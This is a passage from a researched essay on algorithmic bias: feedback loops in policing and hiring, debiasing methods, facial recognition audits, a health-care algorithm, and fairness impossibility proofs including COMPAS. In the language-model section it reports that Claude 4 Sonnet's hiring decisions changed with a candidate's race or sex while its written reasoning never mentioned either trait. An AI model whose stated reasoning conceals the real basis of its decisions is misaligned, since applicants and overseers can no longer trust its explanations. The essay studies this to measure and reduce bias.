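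The ethnic mix of arrests barely differed between days when analysts chose the target areas and days when the algorithm did. Among the Black, Latino and white people arrested, 41% were Black on both kinds of day, and 45% were Latino on the analysts' days compared with 46% on the algorithm's. Inside the target areas, there were nearly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days (326) as on the analysts' (169). But the algorithm had picked places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third.

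The count matters more than the rate for a feedback loop, because each new record adds to the next forecast. A police force that trained its model on arrests would have collected almost twice as many arrests from the algorithm's areas. The Los Angeles algorithm used crimes reported to the police instead, so its results are weak evidence about systems that learn from arrests. The Black share of arrests inside the target areas rose from 49% to 56%. A test that compared arrests within each division found that the rise was consistent with chance, but the trial had so few arrests that it could easily have missed a real shift of that size.

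The trial compared an algorithm with an analyst, so finding no difference does not show that the arrests were fair. If officers arrested Black residents at twice the rate their offending would justify, whichever map they carried, the ethnic mix of arrests would be the same on both kinds of day, and equally unjust. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot show whether arrests are themselves biased. The analysis also leaves out stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests are only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

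The design would also have hidden a slow feedback loop. The analysts could later use any crime that officers recorded on an algorithm day, so feedback would have affected both sides of the comparison. Detecting it would probably require assigning whole districts to one method for years. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, disclosed that they had co-founded PredPol.

A trial in Pittsburgh tested whether extra patrols have to produce extra arrests. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of the city's six police zones in half. For a year, officers made extra patrols of predicted hot spots in one half of each zone and policed those in the other half as usual, switching halves every week. Serious violent crime was 25% lower in the hot spots with extra patrols, a difference of 24 crimes. Across more than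 24,000 patrols, officers made only four arrests during a patrol or in the half-hour after it.

The researchers chose to forecast serious violence partly because people tend to report it whether or not police are nearby. Officers were also told to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, so their patrols would add few arrests to later data. But the trial covered only 0.5% of the city at a time, and no area received the extra patrols two weeks running, so it did not test what happens when forecasts keep sending officers to the same place.

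### People who learn from a biased program

Laboratory experiments give better evidence that bias grows. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers then labelled 65% of new sets "sad".

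Another 50 people did the same task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. They had answered "sad" 50% of the time before interacting with the network. By the last of six blocks of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they were not simply copying it. When a separate group saw other people's answers instead, their judgements did not change detectably.

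The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on random labels, 53% of which said "sad". The faces held no information about the labels, so the best guess was always the more common label, and the network answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. The random-label result resembles the hiring threshold, which turned a difference in promotion rates into an interview list with no women.

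The network also preserved an error that people were already correcting. The original participants answered "sad" 57% of the time in their first block of trials but only 52% afterwards. The network learned from all their answers together and passed the error on to people who had just stopped making it.

One pass through this loop raised the bias from 3 points to 11. In the toy model of Bohdal and colleagues, that would be a β of nearly 4, or about 2 averaged over all six blocks. But the researchers did not retrain the network on the new answers, so the experiment does not show whether a second pass would increase the bias further. It also did not test how long the effect lasts. In a different task, where people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted people's estimates by only about 5 points over five blocks. An accurate algorithm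 made people's estimates more accurate.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Those who looked at the generated images picked a white man 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards. Among those who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

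Hiring recommendations can have a much larger immediate effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates with help from a simulated AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose white and non-white men equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the recommendations were severely biased, they picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. If an employer used those choices as training labels, the next model would learn the bias from decisions that appeared to be human. The experiment did not train a model on the choices, and it measured how far people follow a recommendation while they can see it, not what they learn from it.

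### Image searches and hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, examined whether society and a search engine influence each other. They searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, repeated the exercise three months later for 52 countries, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. Countries with more gender inequality tended to get a higher proportion of men in their results. The correlation was about 0.5, so national inequality accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries. Men made up around 90% of the people shown for Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half for Iceland and Finland.

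The researchers then showed 130 Americans sets of pictures of people in four obscure occupations, such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). Some sets had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. Participants had to choose between a man and a woman to hire, and were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing a balanced set. In two follow-up experiments, with 137 and 128 people, sets with a majority of women moved choices further towards women.

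That is a large effect, but most of it came from the balanced pictures. Participants assumed from the start that these workers were men. In the first experiment, that assumption stayed about the same among those who saw male-dominated pictures and reversed among those who saw balanced ones. This is better evidence that biased results help an inequality persist than that they make it grow, although the male-dominated pictures did strengthen the assumption in the first follow-up.

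Vlasceanu and Amodio chose unfamiliar jobs so that participants would have few existing beliefs about them, which probably made their opinions easier to change. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites an earlier finding that image results shift people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by about 7%. Nobody traced the rest of the loop, from hiring choices to later search results, and the comparison between countries cannot establish causation.

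### Models retrained on model output

As more online text and images come from AI, developers may train new models on the output of old ones. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, tested the consequences with real models and a simulated internet. In each round, they added 5,000 examples to the training data. The current model labelled either half or 80% of them, and the rest had human labels. They then trained a new model on all the data collected so far.

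One experiment used photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90% of them female. After 16 rounds of feedback, this rose to 95% when the model supplied half the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. Feedback increased the bias, but most of the rise from 70% (20 of the 25 to 27 percentage points) came before any feedback. For activities with mostly men, the predictions became more male.

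Other biases barely changed. In a collection where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. A language model (software that generates text by predicting what comes next) produced toxic sentences 14.5% of the time both before and after 13 rounds.

Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose two-thirds are labeled "nurse" and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two jobs. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse, making the next dataset more skewed. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time will leave the proportion unchanged.

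They also proved that if each round adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels, and a model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ, total amplification cannot exceed δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow. With a δ of one percentage point, the limit is 2 points when humans supply half the new labels and 5 when they supply a fifth. With the 20-point exaggeration in the activity photographs, the limit when humans supply a fifth is 100 points, which is too high to be informative. The theorem assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does. If that holds, a steady supply of human labels can stop bias from compounding every round, even when models exaggerate the bias in their data.

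In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a small language model on human-written biographies. They then gave it the openings of human-written biographies to complete and trained it on the results, repeating this five times. To measure bias, they tested how well the model identified the occupations of men and women in real biographies, and combined the gender gaps in accuracy across 28 occupations into one score. The score rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after the initial training on human-written biographies, and to 19.4 after the five repetitions.

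The growth depended on how the model wrote the biographies. When it composed them from a few examples instead of completing real ones, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. The gap may have narrowed because the model was losing the ability to tell occupations apart for anyone. By the fifth round, its score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

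Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap had already reached 15.8 while the knowledge score was almost unchanged. But the gap grew most in the fourth round, after the knowledge score had dropped to 36%. They used one dataset and a model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

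### Language models that choose between people

A model can develop a bias through its own decisions even if it starts with none. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models began to assign different groups to different tasks. They did so less fairly than human participants, and newer and larger models were worse. The likely mechanism is similar to selective labels. After an early success with one group, the model has reason to keep choosing it, so it never learns that another group would have done as well. The study measured bias growing from zero, but the groups and the consequences were artificial.

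Most tests of hiring with realistic applications measure bias at only one point in time, and their results disagree. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models from ten providers and found that they shared hiring biases, so an applicant rejected by one model may do no better with another. It warns that widespread use of such models could shut some demographic groups out of the whole labour market. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups and found little or no group bias on average when models had a clear job description to match applicants against. It also cautions that finding no significant difference does not prove neutrality. Neither result shows whether bias is growing.

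Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models preferred CVs they had written themselves, even when quality was equal. In simulated shortlisting, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who submitted human-written CVs. This bias could start a loop without involving race or sex, because applicants who learned of it would have a reason to switch to the employer's model. Xu did not follow the labour market to see whether they do.

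### Professional opinion and the remaining gap

Many people who build these systems regard bias as a societal feedback loop. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation posted online in 2026. The practitioners attributed bias to historical inequities, exclusionary design assumptions and employers who put speed ahead of ethical reflection, and they doubted that technical corrections alone could ensure fairness. Practitioners may notice pressures that an experiment leaves out, but the interviews record their beliefs and don't measure changes in any system's output. The dissertation also starts from the premise that AI systems amplify social inequity, for which its introduction cites earlier work.

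The evidence that bias grows over many rounds of real decisions therefore still comes almost entirely from simulations. This applies to patrols concentrating in one district, applicants giving up after repeated refusals, and a lender's model becoming harsher towards a group with each retraining. The experiments make such loops more plausible because they show that models can exaggerate a bias and that people can absorb it, but they do not show how often these steps form a loop in practice, or how large the resulting inequality becomes. To find out, a lender would have to track its applicants through several retrainings and run its model alongside a second one trained on records that the first model's decisions had not influenced.

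## Which biases have technical fixes reduced?

Technical fixes have greatly reduced bias in software that analyses faces and in an American health-care program. In both cases, researchers could check the output against a good independent measure of the truth. Results for language models are mixed. One widely used training method hid a prejudice without removing it, while a newer method that edits the model's internal calculations did better in tests.

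### Software compared with people

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made the best-known case for technical fixes in a 2019 New York Times essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, drawing on two studies he helped run. For the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand sent thousands of invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, while otherwise similar CVs with typically Black names got one for every 15. The experiment took months of covert work and gave nobody a way to change the managers' minds. The second, from 2019, examined the health-care program that used cost as a proxy for need. The researchers found the bias by analysing records, traced it to one design choice and worked with the manufacturer on a replacement.

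Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein turned this into a legal argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager accused of discrimination can deny it, and may sincerely not know whether the accusation is true. If a model made the decision, an investigator can rerun the application with only the applicant's sex changed, and check which outcome the designers chose to predict. They add that this requires organisations to keep the data and the model and let investigators examine them.

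Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues also compared a model with New York City's bail judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In their simulation, the model could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants without increasing missed court dates, while reducing racial disparities. The result shows what better predictions could achieve, but no real judge followed the model's advice, so its effect in court remained untested.

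*Why AI bias may be easier to fix than humanity's*, a 2023 World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes that governments or companies build databases containing people's sex, race, disability, health and income. Organisations would test their models against these databases before launch. The tests would make bias easier to find, but the databases would put a great deal of sensitive information in one place.

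I think the argument is right about software that outsiders can inspect, but a rejected applicant usually can't inspect anything. The health-care researchers had patients' records, the program's scores and a cooperative manufacturer.

### Three places to make a correction

Researchers use "debiasing" for any change to a model's data, training or outputs that reduces a measured difference between groups. The invented promotion files, in which 40% of 600 men and 25% of 400 women were promoted, can show how each kind of change works.

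Reweighting changes the data by making some records count more than others during training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a version that sets the weights so that the label no longer depends on sex. Across the company, 34% of employees were promoted. If that rate had applied to both sexes, the files would have included 136 promoted women instead of 100, so each promoted woman gets a weight of 136/100, or 1.36.

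| Employees | Number in the files | Number at a 34% rate for both sexes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted men | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Other men | 360 | 396 | 1.10 |
| Promoted women | 100 | 136 | 1.36 |
| Other women | 300 | 264 | 0.88 |

A model that uses only sex will now give everyone a score of 34%, and a company with a 30% threshold will interview everyone. But a model that uses career breaks may still score women lower on average if more women take them and they go with slower promotion. Other corrections to data include the discount for crimes that patrols find and Amsterdam's reweighting of the training data for a welfare model.

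A developer can instead change the training objective, which is normally just prediction error, by adding a penalty for the gap between the groups:

total = average squared error + λ × (men's average score − women's average score)²

The number λ sets the weight given to the gap. At λ = 0 the scores stay at 40% and 25%. At λ = 0.24 they become 37% and 29.5%, which halves the gap. But the women are just below the 30% threshold, so the company still interviews every man and no women. A larger λ brings both scores closer to 34%.

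The last option is to leave the model alone and change the threshold. Setting the threshold for women at 25% would put all of them on the interview list. This correction is the easiest to make and to see, which can be a legal problem. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

All three corrections are meant to remove a difference in the files, whatever caused it. If managers passed over able women, a score of 34% may be closer to women's real ability than 25% was. If the files accurately record how the company works, the corrected model overestimates how many women will win promotion there. The company may still prefer the corrected model because it doesn't want to continue the inequality, but the women it hires will face the same obstacles as before.

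### Faces

Facial analysis is the clearest case of data bias that shrank after companies improved their data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, the worst program for each group misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, 12% of darker-skinned men, 7% of lighter-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men.

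Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022), an essay by Buolamwini's former teacher, attributes the errors to training data such as Labelled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that was 78% male and 84% white. IBM responded to criticism partly by building a new dataset with images from Bollywood films. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21–35% to 2–17%. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites this as evidence that public audits can prompt real changes. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, so publicity probably mattered as well as technical knowledge.

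*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) still found smaller gaps in commercial programs. On photographs of cricketers from richer countries, Microsoft's program was about 3 percentage points less accurate for women than for men, and Face++ was about 10 points less accurate.

Police mostly use face recognition, which compares a photograph with a database and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects to judging this technology by studies of gender classification, which is a different technology. Face recognition can still be biased for a similar reason. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, training an algorithm on images of too few people from one group can shift its similarity scores for that group. The software may then give two different Black women a higher score than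 two different white women, and a single match threshold will produce more false matches among Black women.

In 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested two facial recognition algorithms for bias by searching photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody photographs. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that police used to search their national database, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers an algorithm intended for a new national service. A false positive here is a search that returns a candidate when the person is not in the database. Cognitec and Idemia use different scales for their thresholds.

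| Result | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Cognitec, threshold 0.9 | Idemia, threshold 2212 | Idemia, threshold 3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, all | 2.7% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| True matches missed, all | 1.0% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

Raising Cognitec's threshold to 0.9 removed its false positives but shifted the disparity to missed matches. The algorithm missed 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people. Idemia's algorithm made no errors at a threshold of 3500. Even at a looser setting, its false positive rate for Black people was 1.6 times the rate for white people, compared with more than 100 times for Cognitec's algorithm at 0.8.

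The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often search with security-camera stills, and the laboratory warns that poorer images may need a different threshold. The sample was also small. If one Black woman in 25 were prone to false matches, a test with 60 Black women would miss the problem about 9% of the time. The laboratory also didn't investigate why Idemia's algorithm did better, so its design may explain the result as much as its data. A 2019 NIST study gives some support to the data explanation, because some algorithms developed in Asia lacked the large gap between Asian and white faces that was common elsewhere.

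Progress across the industry is uneven. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that demographic disparities were falling among the newest programs that estimate age from a face. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported in September that disparities persisted in software that checks whether two photographs show the same person.

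Police forces also have to adopt a better algorithm before it can reduce bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that the government had bought a new algorithm and that trained staff checked every potential match in the meantime. But Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In November 2026, police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

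Some inequality would remain even if the algorithm were equally accurate for everyone. A false match is usually someone from the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales but account for nearly 10% of the arrests that the National Physical Laboratory used in its calculations. If searches follow the same pattern, Black people's share of false matches will be more than twice their share of the population. The laboratory found that who police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

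### From cost to illness

The health-care study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Mullainathan, tested a correction to the label. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. At the score that automatically identified a patient for this help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients.

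The researchers trained new models on the same patients with different labels. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 27%. The manufacturer then confirmed the original bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and a new version that combined predictions of cost and health reduced this gap by 84%.

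Whether this was a data fix depends on what the program was for. If hospitals wanted to help the sickest patients, cost was a bad proxy and the researchers corrected an error. But an insurer could reasonably say that it wanted to prevent expensive emergencies, that its cost records were accurate and that the model predicted costs well. For that insurer, predicting illness instead would change the program's purpose. The combined label looks to me like a compromise between the two aims, and data could not have determined how much weight to give each.

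The new label may still make patients who see doctors less often look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The 84% measures a change in scores, and the study did not follow patients to see whether their health improved. Changing the label also does not address the reasons the health system spent less on Black patients.

### Language models

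Developers often train language models with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training removes racial prejudice. They gave 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, tweets in African American English or standardised American English and asked about the people who wrote them, without mentioning race in the prompts.

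When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for speakers of African American English it favoured "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a short text was the only evidence, they convicted 69% of dialect speakers and 62% of other defendants. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 28% of dialect speakers and 23% of other defendants.

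To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0. For dialect speakers it went from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference consistent with chance. The models also differed in other ways, so human feedback may not be the only cause of these results. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. These models are now old, but the results show that a developer who checks only what a model says about race could wrongly conclude that the training worked.

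Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a similar problem with written instructions not to discriminate. These instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points under the same instructions. The bias consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and it persisted when they deleted the diversity-related phrases from one company's description. In one test, 63 CVs got a different decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

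Karvonen and Marks's remedy changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction that tracks race. Whenever the model processed an application, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' averages along that direction were 2 and 6, for example, every application would be set to 4. They did the same for sex. They left the rest of the activations unchanged, so the model could still distinguish a good CV from a bad one.

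This cut the gap to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit signals of race in artificial examples. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed commercial model cannot make it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and did not test dialect. Most of their scenarios also lacked a detailed job description, which may matter because the 2026 hiring test with 400 first names found little or no average bias when models had one. More fundamentally, the edit only makes a model treat two identical CVs alike, so a group that has had fewer chances to build good CVs will still get fewer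 interviews.

### Using bias as evidence

Some researchers prefer to use a model's bias to investigate the institution that produced the data, which doesn't require removing the bias first. In 2022 Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a model that forecast crime in Chicago about a week ahead. They then simulated rises in crime to examine how police would respond. The simulations suggested that extra enforcement went to wealthier neighbourhoods and drew resources away from poorer ones.

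Ziosi's *Rethinking algorithmic bias* describes how people in Chicago reacted to the evidence. She and Dasha Pruss interviewed 18 community organisations, academics and public officials, and found that they used it in six ways. Some interviewees wanted police to distribute patrols more fairly. Others wanted to expose police misconduct, fund community repair, or spend more on housing, education and health care because they saw crime as a result of poverty and racism. Some rejected the tool entirely, arguing that it would help to optimise a system of surveillance and imprisonment that they wanted to dismantle. Interviewees with experience of the criminal justice system tended to see the bias as systemic, and Ziosi argues that policymakers should give their views particular weight. But a few people concluded from the same findings that enforcement was uneven because crime was unevenly distributed.

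## Why can statistics alone not settle what is fair?

Before developers can debias a model, someone has to decide which difference between groups to measure. Critics give four main reasons why this decision cannot be made by statistics alone. Hiding a protected characteristic from a model does not make it fair, and definitions of fairness conflict with one another. Some outcomes have no unbiased record to correct towards, and many fairness measures take existing inequality as their starting point. Only satisfying the conflicting definitions together is mathematically impossible. A missing record can make correction impossible in practice, and the other two reasons show only that someone has to choose.

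### Hiding a person's sex or race

Hiding sex or race from a model often fails because other data act as proxies for them, and it can also harm the group it is meant to protect. The *Interim report* (2019) of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the UK government, gives the example of a score that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men, so a score that ignores sex would probably lead to disproportionately harsh sentences for women.

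Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical criminal records, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend. A model that does not use sex as an input gives everyone a score of 36%, because 360 of the 1,000 people would reoffend. A court that detains anyone scoring above 30% would then detain all 200 women. If the model used sex, it would score the women at 20%, and the court would release them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use sex-specific tools for this reason.

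The same thing can happen with race. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Sandra Mayson (2019) draws on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were weak evidence of a Black man's risk. Three arrests were unusual for a white man and a much stronger warning sign. A race-blind model would treat the two men as equally risky. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that past arrests predicted reoffending differently for different races and dropped arrests from its tool, which made the tool less accurate.

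Deleting the trait also makes bias harder to detect. An employer that removes ethnicity from its files but keeps postcodes may be unable to check whether the postcodes act as a proxy for ethnicity. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that some organisations collect no diversity data because they worry that people will suspect them of misusing it.

*Stretching Human Laws* (2022) proposes a compromise for US employers, in which the model uses race during training but not when it assesses an applicant. This is meant to let developers reduce bias without breaking the law against treating applicants differently by race. A similar compromise over sex would not help the 200 women, because a model that does not use sex when it assesses applicants has to give people with identical records identical scores.

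A fair model is still possible, since a model that knows a person's sex can correct the women's scores. But the same argument from accuracy supports the Austrian employment service's deduction for women, which also matched the data. Using sex as an input helps women when a court predicts reoffending but hurts them when an official predicts who will find work. Anyone who wants to allow the first use and forbid the second needs a reason other than accuracy.

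### Two fair rules for one loan

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) uses a bank loan to illustrate how definitions of fairness conflict. One rule gives men and women the same chance of getting the loan. Another gives the same chance to men and women *who earn the same income*. Both sound fair, but they conflict because men in Britain earn more than women on average.

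Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have high incomes. The bank lends to 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners of each sex. This satisfies the rule that men and women with similar incomes should be approved at the same rate, but it breaks the rule that men and women overall should be, because 60 men and 50 women get loans. The bank could approve ten more low-earning women to even out the totals, but it would then be lending to 47% of low-earning women and 30% of low-earning men.

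The review calls it mathematically impossible to satisfy both rules while the pay gap exists. Strictly speaking, this bank could do it by lending to high and low earners at the same rate, but that would mean ignoring income, which it presumably considers relevant. More precise income data would not resolve the underlying disagreement, which is over whether income is a legitimate reason to refuse someone when women's lower pay may itself be unjust.

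### Why error rates cannot all match

A less obvious conflict arises between measures of error. Take a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend, and define four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who would reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who would reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
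- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who would not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* would reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these together gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who would not reoffend gives the formula in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

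FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of the other reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
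| Would not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Among people who would not reoffend, the tool flags those in the first group four times as often. The whole difference comes from *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second.

A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. To lower the first group's rate to 4.4% while keeping flags 80% accurate, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. The developer could instead let PPV differ, for instance by making the tool worse for the second group, so that it wrongly flags 280 people there rather than 70. Both error rates would then match across the groups, but a flag in the second group would be right only half the time, and nobody in the first group would be better off.

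Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They asked for three things. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that of the people scored at 30%, about 30% reoffend. People who would reoffend should have the same average score in both groups (call it *x*), and so should people who would not (call it *y*). Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, which means that

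*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or equivalently *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, only one value of *p* satisfies this equation, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, when the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

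This impossibility is real, but the size of the gap can change. If 95% of the tool's flags were correct and it still missed 30% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the table would fall to 3.7% and 0.9%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the difference would shrink from 13 percentage points to less than 3. Better data can therefore spare many people a false flag even when it cannot make the error rates equal.

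### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known real case involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. US judges can use the score when deciding on bail. Chouldechova describes a 2016 study by the news organisation ProPublica, which examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants.

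Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. The two sides defined fairness differently, and the figures supported each side under its own definition.

In the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova reanalysed, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raised the ratio further. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Letting PPV differ slightly between the groups would have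 allowed a much wider range of error rates, and Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice.

The two definitions matter to different people. A judge needs a score of 7 to indicate the same risk of reoffending whatever a defendant's race, because otherwise she has a reason to interpret the scores differently by race. A defendant who would not reoffend cares how likely he is to get a high score.

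The formula proves that some gap had to exist, but the gap may have been larger than necessary. The formula therefore does not clear COMPAS of bias, although people sometimes use it that way. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Her analysis relies on recorded outcomes, which she warns may be misleading.

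### Records that nobody can check

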